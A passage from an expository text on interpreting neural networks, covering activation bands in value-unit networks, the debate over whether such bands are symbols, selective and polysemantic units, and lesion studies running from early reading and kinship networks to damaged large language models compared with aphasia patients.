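The network's bands covered all of these conditions except the last. Berkeley attributes the omission to the restricted training set, which never required the network to check whether the conclusion had the right sign. "If A then B; A; therefore not B" meets the other four conditions but is invalid. The four-condition rule predicts that the trained network would accept such arguments, which could be tested by presenting them to it.

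The close match with a textbook rule is impressive for a network that received only examples. But the researchers assembled the rule by combining features from ten separate plots, and it may describe the network's behaviour without corresponding to any step in its processing. Lesion experiments on this network then led to a dispute about whether the rule corresponds to such a step, which a later section covers.

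### A network for family relationships

Most bands in other networks of value units did not have such familiar contents. Piercey and Dawson (1999) argued this in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, using a variant of a task that Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 1986. The network received a person and a relationship, such as "Victoria, father", and had to name the relative. There were 312 questions, 52 about each of six families with identical trees.

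Nine input units encoded the person: three for the family, one for the gender, two for the generation and three to distinguish people of the same generation. Another 12 input units stood for the 12 relationships. Six hidden value units connected these to nine output units, which encoded the answer in the same way as the person. Training lasted 2,734 passes through the questions, until every output was within 0.1 of its target.

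All six hidden units had clear bands. Units 0 and 4 represented the family, and the other four were independent of it, so they could handle the same relationship in all six trees. The network used coarse coding, in which the overlap between bands identified the answer, and none of those four units had a band for a particular person.

When the question was "Who is Victoria's father?", Victoria's code was "female, generation 2, person 2". The four units had activations in these bands:

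| Hidden unit | Band | Questions in the band | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 156 | The relationship is neither aunt nor uncle |
| 2 | B | 12 | Mother or father of the female person 2 in generation 2 |
| 3 | D | 36 | Wife or husband of a person 2 in generation 1, or father or mother of a person 2 in generation 2 |
| 5 | A | 156 | The relative is male |

Only the male person 1 in generation 1 fits all four descriptions, and in Victoria's family that is Christopher. If the question is about Victoria's mother instead, unit 5 moves to its band H and the other three units stay in the same bands. The only person who fits all four descriptions is then the female person 1 in generation 1.

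Not every unit was needed in this example. Unit 2's band contains two questions per family, and knowing that the relative is male leaves one of them. Without unit 2, the remaining bands would leave three questions per family. Unit 2 is much less informative for most other questions, because 240 of the 312 questions fall in a band with no definite feature.

The two units for family show how a band can be clear to a researcher but insufficient for the network. Unit 0 had six bands of 52 questions, one for each family, so anyone looking at its plot could tell which family a question was about. Piercey and Dawson say that the output units nevertheless needed unit 4 as well. The order of the bands suggests why:

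| Unit 0's band | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Code in the output units | 011 | 001 | 010 | 101 | 110 | 100 |

The middle digit of the code alternates between 1 and 0 from one band to the next. If the bands run from low activation to high, an output unit receiving only unit 0's signal would have to turn on for A, C and E and off for B, D and F. A value unit cannot do this because it has only one peak, even though unit 0's activation contains all the information needed.

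### Why bands form

The gaps between bands might come from the network, its inputs or its activation function. A network from Dawson's book *Connectionist Representations of Tonal Music* shows how all three contribute. It learned to identify 12 types of four-note chord in every key, 144 chords in all, using seven hidden value units. Each of its 12 input units stood for one note of the octave and was either on or off.

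In one hidden unit, the weights from C, D, E, F♯, G♯ and A♯ all had one sign, and those from the other six notes had the opposite sign. A four-note chord can divide between these two sets in only three ways: 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2. If every weight were 0.4 or −0.4 and μ were 0, the total input would be ±1.6, ±0.8 or 0, and the activation would be 0.0003, 0.13 or 1. The unit's actual activation was zero for 24 chords, between 0.11 and 0.20 for 48, and between 0.99 and 1 for 72, and the chords in each band are the ones this calculation predicts.

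The bands are separate because each note is either present or absent and the weights are nearly equal in size. The designer chose the all-or-nothing inputs, and training produced the weights. If notes could be partly present, intermediate totals could fill the gaps between the bands.

An S-shaped unit with the same weights and a threshold of 0 would have five bands, at about 0.17, 0.31, 0.50, 0.69 and 0.83. The bell-shaped function gives only three because it treats positive and negative totals alike. So banding doesn't require a value unit, but in practice it depends heavily on the activation function. According to Dawson and Medler, the 1995 study found that bands were not typical of networks with S-shaped units. Dawson writes in his book that Berkeley and Cengiz Gunay reported them in some such networks in 2004.

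Sometimes the task forces a sigmoid unit to use distinct activation levels. In a small network from 1986, a single hidden unit had to carry enough information to distinguish four inputs, and it learned four activation levels of roughly 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.

### Whether bands are symbols

Berkeley concluded that the logic network gives prima facie grounds for regarding connectionist networks as symbolic systems, at least on Vera and Simon's broad definition of a symbol. An activation of unit 8 designates a connective, but it is also one of Smolensky's subsymbols, so symbols and subsymbols may differ less than people had supposed.

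Piercey and Dawson called the conclusion premature. They pointed out that bands with simple contents, like those of unit 8, are rare in networks of value units. In Dawson's chord network, only four of the 31 bands were limited to a single type of chord, counting two names for the same notes as one type. One unit's band might contain four types of chord and another unit's band six, with only the "added ninth" chord in common.

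Their other objection applies even when each band has a simple content. They argued that Berkeley had considered what the bands represent but not how the network processes them. A conventional program might join the symbols for "male" and "parent" into a larger expression and later take them apart, but an output unit in the kinship network multiplies each hidden activation by a weight and adds the results, whatever the bands mean. Dawson's book describes this geometrically, with the output unit responding to points near a particular plane in activation space. The book adds that the result is equivalent to finding the overlap between bands, so "overlap" correctly describes what the network achieves, though no unit compares two sets.

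This is a persuasive objection to calling the bands symbols in Touretzky and Pomerleau's stricter sense. It would be weaker if the same band made the same contribution in many combinations, but the evidence from the kinship network is mixed. Band A of unit 5 contains all 156 questions whose answer is male, whoever the question is about, so the network appears to reuse "male". The output code has a unit for gender, which favored such a band during training. But the 36 questions about mothers are split between two of unit 5's bands according to whose mother it is, so unit 5 has no single state for "mother". The network was also trained on all 312 questions, which left no new combinations to test.

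An intervention would give more direct evidence than any of the plots. An experimenter could move unit 5 from band A to band H while the network is answering the question about Victoria's father, changing nothing else. If the bands have the contents that Piercey and Dawson gave them, the answer should change from Christopher to Christopher's wife. Making the same change during questions about other people would show how much its effect depends on the rest of the pattern.

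### Selective units in larger networks

In the kinship network, no unit responded to just one person. Later researchers used jittered density plots to look for units that respond to only one thing, and Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found some in recurrent networks built to model short-term memory. Some hidden units were more active for every word containing a particular letter than for any word without it. These units appeared when the network had to remember several words at once, but not when it learned words one at a time.

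Bowers and colleagues explained this with the "superposition catastrophe". Suppose a network represents four words as 1100, 0011, 1010 and 0101. If it holds the first two in memory at once, their patterns add up to 1111, but so do those of the other two. A separate unit for each item avoids the ambiguity.

Image-recognition networks identify one picture at a time, so this explanation gives no reason to expect such units in them. But several groups had reported "object detectors" in these networks' hidden layers. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) mentions units for eyes, faces and creases in clothing, as well as units for quotation marks in recurrent networks trained on text.

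Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, showed that such reports depend on how researchers measure selectivity. They recorded from 5,210 hidden units in AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, using 721,536 photographs that it had classified correctly. One unit looked like a detector for Monarch butterflies, because 59 of the 60 photographs that activated it most showed one. This gave it a "precision" of 0.98. It also scored 0.92 on a common index that compares average activations:

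selectivity = (mean for the category − mean for the rest) / (mean for the category + mean for the rest)

The unit's average activation for Monarchs was 39.2, so a score of 0.92 means that its average for everything else was about 1.6. But the 59 were less than 5% of the 1,241 Monarch photographs. Another 72 did not activate the unit at all, and the rest were spread over its whole range, forming no band on a jittered density plot.

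Gale and colleagues also looked for the activation threshold that best separated Monarchs from other images, but most of the images above it were not Monarchs. Even a fairly selective unit could produce this result, because only about one photograph in 580 showed a Monarch. A threshold that excluded 99% of the other images would still let through about 7,200 of them. The unit carries considerable information about Monarchs, and Gale and colleagues suggest that it responds to unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other categories. This makes it more like a coarsely tuned unit in the kinship network than a symbol for the butterfly.

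None of the 5,210 units responded more strongly to every image of one category than to all other images. At most, 8% of a category's images activated a unit more strongly than all other images did. Gale and colleagues also plotted the responses of supposed bus detectors from two other image networks and found them no more selective. They caution that the memory networks with perfectly selective units were very small, so the difference might be due to size instead of the superposition catastrophe. Larger recurrent networks also have highly selective units, and one team used the term "grandmother cell" for units in a language model, but Gale and colleagues had not yet applied their measures to these.

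### Units that respond to several things

Many units in language models respond to more than one thing, a property researchers call polysemanticity. One likely reason is that a network has more features to represent than it has units.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, proposed that such a unit may still keep its contents apart by using a different range of activation for each. This resembles the band method, but they started from the other end. Berkeley and colleagues found gaps first and then asked what the patterns in each band had in common. Haider and colleagues started with labelled texts, such as news stories about sport, business, technology and world affairs. For each label, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of a unit's activation and defined its range as

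mean ± 2.5 standard deviations

In the most responsive units, the activations for each label formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution. The distributions for different labels had different means and overlapped little. They overlapped more in less responsive units and in early layers.

Unlike the studies of bands, this one included interventions. In GPT-2, Haider and colleagues chose the half of the units in the next-to-last layer that responded most to one type of news story, and set them to zero. Accuracy fell by 87 percentage points on that type and by 16 on the others. With range masking, which sets a unit to zero only if its activation is within the range for the chosen type, the losses were 85 and 6 points. Llama-3.2-3B, a larger model, lost about 93 points on the chosen type with either method, but on the other types it lost 66 points without range masking and 48 with it. Range masking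 also did much less damage to Llama's general text prediction.

The interventions show that the model uses activity in these ranges, but not that the ranges are discrete. Two ranges of equal width are fully separate only if their means are at least five standard deviations apart. Stories near the edge of one unit's technology range also involved business, as if the content changed gradually with the activation. Removing part of a unit's activity should do less harm to the other categories whenever the distributions differ, even if there is no gap between them.

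Some of the separation probably arose because Haider and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify these texts, which should push the categories apart in the next-to-last layer. They did not fine-tune Llama this way, and range masking was much less precise in that model.

The study also defined polysemanticity broadly, counting a unit as polysemantic if it was among the 30% most active for more than one label. In GPT-2, over 60% of the top units for positive film reviews were also top units for negative ones, compared with 30% expected by chance. But a unit that responds to both might be responding to film reviews in general, or be highly active for any text.

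Combining several units is another way to narrow down a mixed response. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats each unit as the set of inputs that activate it, and a group of units as the overlap of their sets:

θ_M = the inputs that activate every unit in the group *M*

The inputs that activate a single unit may cover several unrelated concepts, while those that match an exact on-or-off pattern across all units may be too few to cover one concept. A group of intermediate size can match a concept more closely, and different concepts may need groups of different sizes. This is coarse coding, as in the kinship network, except that units are classed as active or inactive instead of by bands of activity. The units here belong to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that researchers train to break a model's activity into simpler features.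 Their main purpose is to replace mixed units with ones that have a single meaning, so mixed responses in them suggest that the replacement is incomplete.

*Bag of Dims* disputes the need for such auxiliary networks. It presents evidence that the individual dimensions of a transformer's hidden states already encode semantic features. A researcher can find these features by running the model once and counting how many dimensions have the expected sign. The paper reports the same result in an audio model for all 50 categories of sound tested. If this holds up, single dimensions have meanings without any change of axes. But the method identifies a feature from the signs of several dimensions together, so only the signs are discrete and the content still depends on a combination of dimensions.

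## Damaging networks to find what their parts do

A hidden unit can have a clear band for every category and still make no difference to the network's answers. The simplest way to find out whether a unit matters is to disable it and see what the network can no longer do. Neuropsychologists have long used a similar method, inferring what brain regions do from the problems people have after a stroke or head injury. With a network, the researcher can choose exactly what to damage, then restore the original weights and try again thousands of times.

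### The lesion procedure

A typical lesion study has six steps:

1. Train the network, freeze its weights and record its performance.
2. Choose a target, such as a unit, a set of connections, a layer or a direction in activation space.
3. Damage the target.
4. Run a range of inputs through the network, recording the wrong answers themselves as well as how many there are.
5. If the damage has a random element, repeat it many times and average the results.
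6. Compare the results with the undamaged network, and with copies that have the same amount of damage in random places.

Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, describe five common kinds of damage:

| Kind of damage | What the researcher does |
|---|---|
| Severing connections | Sets a random proportion of the weights to 0 |
| Perturbing weights | Adds random noise to every weight |
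| Removing units | Sets all the outgoing weights of a random proportion of units to 0 |
| Activation noise | Adds random noise to the units' activations |
| Scaling weights | Multiplies every weight by the same factor between 0 and 1 |

Each kind of damage has a single setting for severity. Scaling always has the same effect at a given severity, but the other four kinds depend on chance, so one lesion may not be typical. Researchers usually leave the units' thresholds intact.

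In language models, researchers more often change activations than weights. They set a unit to 0, to its average, or to the value it takes for a different input. The choice of replacement value can change the result even in the OR/AND network for exclusive-or, where the AND unit averages 0.25 and the OR unit averages 0.75 if the four inputs are equally likely.

| Lesion | Neither true | *p* alone | *q* alone | Both true |
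|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND set to 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR set to 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both lesions of AND leave a network that comes on whenever at least one statement is true, as expected after losing a unit that signals "both". The two lesions of OR cause different failures. Setting OR to 0 has the same effect on the output as a signal that neither statement is true, while setting it to 0.75, which is above the output's threshold, works like a signal that at least one is true, so neither value is neutral. In large models, setting units to 0 can also push activations outside their normal range. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects to the practice for this reason, since the resulting harm may be unrelated to the units' importance.

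Early studies found that different kinds of damage had much the same effects, and many researchers came to assume this. Guest and colleagues tested the assumption on a model of how people name objects. With one training set, severing connections impaired naming in general, while adding noise to the weights impaired the naming of animals more than that of man-made objects. With an earlier training set for the same model, severing connections impaired the naming of man-made objects more. Guest and colleagues traced the difference to statistical properties of the training items, such as the average number of features in each kind of object. In a second model, which performed everyday sequences of actions, all kinds of damage except scaling had equivalent effects.

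### Single and double dissociations

A lesion that impairs performance on one task but not another produces a single dissociation. This suggests that the impaired task depends more on the damaged part, but that task might simply be harder, so that any damage would affect it first. A double dissociation requires two lesions, one that impairs task A more than task B and another that impairs B more than A. A difference in difficulty cannot explain this on its own, because both lesions would then impair the harder task more.

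Two reading disorders provide a well-known example. People with surface dyslexia can pronounce invented words such as "zint" but misread irregular words such as "pint". People with phonological dyslexia can read "pint" but not "zint". Many psychologists concluded that the brain has two routes from print to speech, one using spelling rules and the other using the word's meaning.

The table for exclusive-or also contains a double dissociation. With AND at 0, the network is right when exactly one statement is true and wrong when both are. With OR at 0, the reverse holds. This shows that the two units contribute differently, but not what either one represents. It doesn't establish that AND handles "both true" and OR handles "exactly one true", because OR is also on when both are true, and the network without OR gets that case right only because its output never comes on. The next section covers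 other ways dissociations can mislead.

### Damage and relearning in NETtalk

Sejnowski and Rosenberg damaged NETtalk, the network that pronounces English text, by adding a random amount to every weight. Changes of up to 0.5 in either direction had little effect, although the average change of 0.25 was nearly a third of the average size of a weight. Beyond that range, accuracy fell gradually as the changes got larger.

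They then added noise of up to 1.2 to the weights, which changed them by 0.6 on average, and retrained the damaged network. It improved much faster than the original network had from the same level of accuracy. Accuracy was therefore a poor measure of how much each network had learned. The damaged weights presumably still contained much of the original solution.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that no single unit or connection was essential. The slow decline in accuracy fits a distributed representation, and would be surprising if each rule depended on a few precisely set weights. But the damage affected every weight, so it could not show what any particular part did, and the percentage of correct phonemes does not show which distinctions the network lost.

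### A network that reads for meaning

In a small 1986 study, Geoffrey Hinton and Sejnowski had already examined the errors that damage caused. Their network converted 20 three-letter words into patterns of meaning through 20 intermediate units. When they removed one intermediate unit at a time, only 1.4% of the responses were wrong. Of these errors, 59% were the exact meaning of another word, and that word resembled the correct one in spelling or meaning more often than chance would predict.

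This resembles deep dyslexia, a disorder in which people with brain damage may read "river" as "ocean". Nearly all such patients also make visual errors, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals". The two types of error seem to require separate faults, one in recognising the word and one in handling its meaning, so it was puzzling that they almost always occurred together. In 1991 Hinton and Tim Shallice tested whether a single lesion could cause both. *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes that study in detail and extends it.

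Hinton and Shallice used 40 short words, eight from each of five categories: animals, foods, body parts, indoor objects and outdoor objects. Each of 68 meaning units stood for a feature, such as "has legs" or "made of wood", and each word had about 15 features on. The network's 28 letter units fed 40 intermediate units, which fed the meaning units. The meaning units also exchanged signals with 60 "clean-up" units, so the network's activity could change over several steps before settling. After about 1,000 training passes through the words, every meaning unit was within 0.1 of its target.

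The researchers then damaged the network by removing units or connections, or by adding noise to the weights. They made ten random lesions of each type and presented all 40 words again after each one. Because the damaged network rarely produced a word's exact pattern, they accepted the closest word as its response if the cosine between that word's pattern and the network's output was above 0.8 and at least 0.05 higher than the next closest word's. Otherwise they recorded no response.

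An error counted as visual if the response overlapped with the right word in at least one letter, and as semantic if it came from the same category. For "cat", "cot" is a visual error, "dog" a semantic error, "rat" a mixed error and "mug" an unrelated one. If wrong responses were random, about 52% would be unrelated, 30% purely visual, 12% purely semantic and 6% mixed. With one exception, every type of lesion produced more visual, semantic and mixed errors, relative to unrelated ones, than these rates predict. Damage near the letters produced more visual errors and damage near the meaning units more semantic ones, but damage in almost any location produced both.

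Some mixed errors will occur by coincidence, since a visually similar word may happen to come from the right category. If *V* and *S* are the numbers of purely visual and purely semantic errors, and the two kinds of similarity act independently, then

expected mixed errors = *V* × *s*/(1 − *s*) + *S* × *v*/(1 − *v*)

Here *v* is the chance that two words are visually similar (0.36), and *s* is the chance that they belong to the same category (0.18). With 20 purely visual errors and 20 purely semantic ones, about 16 mixed errors should occur by coincidence. For all but one type of lesion, the network made more mixed errors than this, so it was especially likely to confuse words that were similar in both spelling and meaning.

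### Attractors

The explanation depends on how the meaning units settle. Their activity is a point in a 68-dimensional space. A written word first puts the point near the word's meaning, and signals between the meaning units and the clean-up units then move it to the exact pattern. This stable pattern is called an attractor, and the starting points that lead to it form its basin of attraction.

"Cat" and "cot" look alike, so they tend to produce similar starting points, but their meanings are far apart. Training shapes the basins so that the two starting points fall on opposite sides of a boundary. A lesion moves the boundary, so the starting point for "cat" may then lie in the basin for "cot". This gives a visual error, even if the lesion is entirely among the clean-up connections. The same lesion can also cause a semantic error, in which the starting point falls in the basin of a word with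 a similar meaning, such as "dog".

The pattern of errors is better evidence about content than the drop in accuracy. Answering "dog" for "cat" lowers accuracy as much as answering "mug", but a network that makes the first error has kept the information that the word names an animal. If errors like the first are more common than expected by chance, they show which distinctions the damage removed and which survived.

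A damaged network's output can carry information about a word's meaning even when the network gives no response. When Hinton and Shallice removed all the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, the network still read 16 of the 40 words correctly (40%) and gave no response to the other 24. In 22 of those 24 cases, its output was closer to the average pattern for the right category than to that of any other category, where chance would give about five. Removing 30% of the connections from the letter units left 35% of responses correct, but when the network gave no response, its output was closest to the right category only 48% of the time. The two lesions had nearly the same effect on accuracy, but the first left much more information about meaning in the output.

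Attractors also help show whether the states are discrete. In a cluster analysis, the researcher decides where one group ends and another begins, but here the network itself moves nearby starting points to the same final pattern. However, the designers chose the 40 patterns and trained the network to reach them. They also chose the response rule, so Plaut and Shallice replaced it with a second network that turned the patterns of meaning into speech sounds, and varied the connections and the learning procedure. The mixture of errors persisted as long as attractors operated somewhere downstream of the lesion.

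McLeod, Plaut and Shallice (2001) found evidence for attractors in readers without brain damage. An attractor network reproduced a paradoxical pattern of errors that people make when words are hard to see, and its attractors explained the pattern.

A lesion of the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units left one network able to read 75% of the food words, but at most 34% of the words in any other category. The same lesion had no such effect in a second network trained from different random weights. The advantage for food words therefore depended on how the first network had happened to learn the task, so it is weak evidence that knowledge of food is stored elsewhere.

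### Opposite impairments for concrete and abstract words

People with deep dyslexia also read concrete words much better than abstract ones. One patient read 73% of concrete words and 14% of abstract words. Only one known patient, CAV, showed the opposite pattern, reading 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract words.

Plaut and Shallice (1991), in *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*, built a network that could be damaged to produce either pattern. It read 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, in pairs that differed by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact". They gave the concrete words an average of 18.2 features of meaning and the abstract words 4.7, on the theory that people can say more about concrete things than abstract ones. The undamaged network read all 40 words correctly.

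For each set of connections and each severity, they made 50 random lesions. The 1993 article gives the percentages of words that the network then read correctly:

| Connections damaged | Proportion removed | Concrete | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to intermediate units | 20% | 52.7 | 25.4 |
| Intermediate to meaning units | 10% | 54.8 | 26.6 |
| Meaning to clean-up units | 20% | 78.9 | 78.8 |
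| Meaning to clean-up units | 70% | 28.4 | 42.7 |
| Clean-up to meaning units | 70% | 12.2 | 21.6 |

Damage to the direct path from letters to meaning affected abstract words more, and severe damage to the clean-up connections affected concrete words more. This double dissociation arose even though neither set of connections was a store for one type of word. Concrete words have more features, so they send stronger signals to the clean-up units, which can then better compensate for a faulty direct path. Abstract words depend less on the clean-up units and more on the direct path, so severe damage to the clean-up connections affects them less.

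The undamaged network gave this explanation some support. Most clean-up units were close to 0 or 1 for concrete words but stayed near 0.5 for abstract words. Plaut and Shallice had also expected that, before clean-up, the patterns for abstract words would be better organised by meaning than those for concrete words, but they found the reverse.

Semantic errors also made up a larger share of the errors on concrete words (32%) than on abstract words (6%), while visual errors were somewhat more common for abstract words. Plaut and Shallice accepted that the results depended on the difference in features that they had built in, but they were surprised by the reversal under severe clean-up damage, which they had not built in.

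### Rules and exceptions in one network

Bullinaria used the arrangement of hidden activations to explain which words a damaged network would get wrong. His reading network had about ten times as many hidden units as the task required, so that it would tolerate damage. Its clusters had put some irregular words on the wrong side of the boundaries between sounds, but its output weights showed more accurately where each word lay relative to those boundaries.

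Words that follow the usual spelling rules, and common words of all kinds, were generally well inside the right region. A rare exception such as "pint" was close to a boundary. Training on "tint" or "mint" shifted the weights towards the short "i", and training on "pint" had to counteract that shift.

Bullinaria then damaged the network in six ways. The simplest to analyse is scaling. As all the weights shrink towards 0, every hidden activation approaches 0.5, so the position of every word along the direction for phoneme *p* approaches the same value:

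½ Σₕ *w*ₕₚ − *θ*ₚ

Here *w*ₕₚ and *θ*ₚ are the original output weights and threshold for *p*. Scaling the output weights as well does not change which phoneme wins. Since all the words drift in roughly the same direction, those nearest a boundary tend to cross first. As is typical in surface dyslexia, the first errors are therefore mostly on rare exceptions, which the network tends to pronounce by the usual rule, as if "pint" rhymed with "tint".

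Subtracting a fixed amount from the size of each weight, adding noise, removing connections and removing hidden units all had similar but more random effects. Clipping, which limits how large a weight can be, instead moved different words by very different amounts, so a word's closeness to a boundary no longer predicted whether it would fail.

The same units and weights handled both regular words and exceptions, and the exceptions failed first because of where they lay. Someone who saw only the first five results might wrongly conclude that the damage had destroyed a separate store of exceptions. But Bullinaria found no damage that caused the opposite problem, in which the network could read "pint" but not an invented word. The network showed a single dissociation, whereas people show a double one, so he concluded that the theory of two reading routes was still viable.

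### Selecting units in language models

A large language model has far too many units for researchers to test every combination, so recent studies differ mainly in how they choose which to damage. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) sets one unit at a time to 0 and measures the change in accuracy on each of a set of grammar tests:

Δₜ(*u*) = accuracy on test *t* without unit *u* − accuracy with it

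A negative value means the unit helps. In each test, the model chooses between two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. One of the two models in the study has 64 small subnetworks, called "experts", in each layer. Only eight of them are active for any piece of text, and the study treats each expert as a unit. The other model has no experts and serves as a comparison.

Testing units one at a time becomes slow in bigger models. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, instead estimated the importance of all the units at once, in six models with between 24 billion and 123 billion weights. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of inputs that differed slightly but had different correct answers. "The key", for example,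 should lead to "is", and "the keys" to "are". For each unit they calculated

estimated effect = (*a*′ − *a*) × ∂*L*/∂*a*

Here *a* and *a*′ are the unit's activations for the original and alternative inputs, and *L* measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the alternative one. If a unit's activation is 0.2 for "the key" and 1.2 for "the keys", and *L* falls by 0.5 when activation rises by 1, the estimated effect of replacing the first value with the second is −0.5. This estimate is a straight-line approximation, so Han and colleagues checked it with real lesions.

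For each task, they selected the most important 0.1% of units. They then tested the model on every other task, replacing the activations of those units with the values from the alternative input. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The table gives the average fall by the domain for which they had selected the units:

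| Units selected for | Fall on other tasks in the domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Setting the units to 0 or to their average gave similar results. Comparing domains is a better control than random damage, because every lesion affected the same number of units and all of them were important for something. The comparison amounts to a set of double dissociations, and the kinds of errors support this. Lesions of language units caused mistakes in grammar and word endings but largely preserved the model's reasoning, while lesions of physical-reasoning units made the model draw wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

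The separation is incomplete, since the sets of units for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by only 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, which could explain some of the grouping, though Han and colleagues found that similarity in meaning between the inputs did not fully account for the overlap. They also found that GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, had separate units for language but not for the three types of reasoning. But GPT-2 is also much smaller than the other models, so its ability to reason is not the only difference.

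These lesions show which tasks the units serve, but a unit that matters for choosing "is" or "are" could represent the subject's number, or it could help the model find the subject. Swapping in activations from the alternative input can help distinguish these possibilities. If a unit represents number, giving it the value it has for "the keys" should make the model more likely to choose "are", not just more likely to make a mistake.

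### General collapse and selective loss

Some lesions affect nearly everything a model does. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) uses independent component analysis, a statistical method for separating mixed signals, to find groups of units that work together. Disabling ten such groups in GPT-2, which together made up less than 2% of its units, lowered performance, while disabling random units had little effect. In two larger models, lesions of important groups severely damaged the ability to write coherent text. These results show that the groups matter but not what they represent, because a model that can no longer write coherently fails every test of language.

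*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison in Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google. It reports that disabling the weights that compute "keys" in layers 0 to 12 shortened the model's responses by 89%, made their vocabulary much less varied and caused some repetition. Keys help determine which earlier words the model uses. Damaging an equal number of random weights left the length and variety of the responses almost unchanged. Disabling a much larger set of weights, which control the flow of information through the feed-forward parts of the same layers, shortened responses by 96%, leaving so little text that there are few errors to analyse.

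Targeted damage may happen to fall on one critical layer, so it is useful to control for the location of the damage as well as to compare it with random damage. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) spreads its lesions proportionally across layers and component types, and compares the result with both an intact model and a randomly damaged one.

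### Comparing models with people who have aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language ability after brain damage, usually from a stroke. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly in simplified grammar but make sense, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) tries to reproduce this contrast by disabling experts involved in grammar in one copy of a model and experts involved in meaning in another. It then compares the output with recorded speech from patients. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that lesions can isolate circuits for particular functions, such as grammatical fluency, but that the profiles for different types of aphasia are highly entangled, so the contrast may be less clean inside a model.

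Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, compared a damaged model with 278 individual patients. The model, LLaVA 1.6, can describe pictures. It named 158 of the 175 pictures in a standard clinical test correctly before any damage, and the researchers used only those. They then multiplied weights in one of its 40 language layers by random factors:

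new weight = *w* × (1 + *ε*)

Here *ε* is random noise with an average of 0 and a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. This is severe damage, since even the mildest setting reverses the sign of about 18% of the affected weights. They also varied the share of the layer's units they damaged, from 10% to 100%. They ran each of the 4,000 combinations of layer, extent and noise 50 times.

A neural classifier sorted the responses into seven categories. For a picture of a butterfly, "moth" is a semantic error, "buttercup" a sound-based error, "dragonfly" a mixture of the two and "flitterfly" an invented word. The other categories are correct responses, unrelated words and no response. For 79.5% of the patients, Yang and colleagues found a lesion that matched the patient's number of responses in all seven categories, within limits based on how much scores vary when people repeat the test. Simulations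 showed that chance agreement in the separate categories could not explain this result, although some matches would occur by chance with 4,000 combinations to search.

The main exception was sound-based errors, the patients' most common type of spoken error. The patients averaged about 20 of them in 175 responses, but the model produced them much less often than the patients who made the most. LLaVA works with written text, so it may not group words by sound. In the Hinton and Shallice network, words with similar spellings started close together, and damage made the network confuse them. Missing types of error can therefore also be a clue to how a network arranges its words.

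The match with patients is much weaker evidence about particular units. As a control, Yang and colleagues restricted the damage to the units most involved in naming pictures, and the proportion of good matches changed by only about one percentage point. Different sets of damaged units could produce the same profile of errors, so a match with a patient does not show what any of those units represent.

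## When damage misleads about what a part represents

Even in a very small network, losing an ability when a part is removed does not prove that the part represents what the ability requires. Suppose two hidden units both turn on when a picture contains a dog, and each then sends 0.8 to an output unit that turns on when its total input exceeds 0.7. Removing one hidden unit lowers the total from 1.6 to 0.8, which is still enough, so an experimenter who removes one unit at a time will find that neither matters. If the output unit's threshold is 1.0 instead, removing either hidden unit turns the output off, and both look essential. The hidden units respond to the same pictures in both networks, so what they represent has not changed. The lesion results differ because the output unit can lose 0.8 of its input and still turn on in the first network, but not in the second.

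### The dispute over the logic network

Berkeley argued that the bands in a network trained on logic problems count as symbols, at least on a broad definition. The best-known attempt to refute this used lesions, and its reasoning goes back to a hypothetical lesion of the kinship network, whose output units needed hidden units 0 and 4 together to identify the right family. Piercey and Dawson argued that with unit 0 removed, a question about family 5 would still put unit 4 in its "family 5" band, but the network would give the wrong answer.

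In 2001 Dawson and Piercey lesioned the logic network itself and argued that the effects showed Berkeley's conclusion to be premature. In their view, the content a band has for an observer can be quite different from the content it has for the network's output units.

In a 2006 reply, Berkeley repeated the lesions and traced the effects to the threshold function that Dawson and Piercey had chosen, which turns graded activations into definite answers. The significant effects disappeared when he used a function much closer to the one in the original studies.

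The cutoff for counting an output as "on" can make a deficit look selective. Suppose a lesion lowers an output that should be 1 to 0.6 for "or" arguments and to 0.4 for "if ... then" arguments. With a cutoff of 0.5, the network fails only on "if ... then". With the same damage, it passes on both at a cutoff of 0.3 and fails on both at 0.9.

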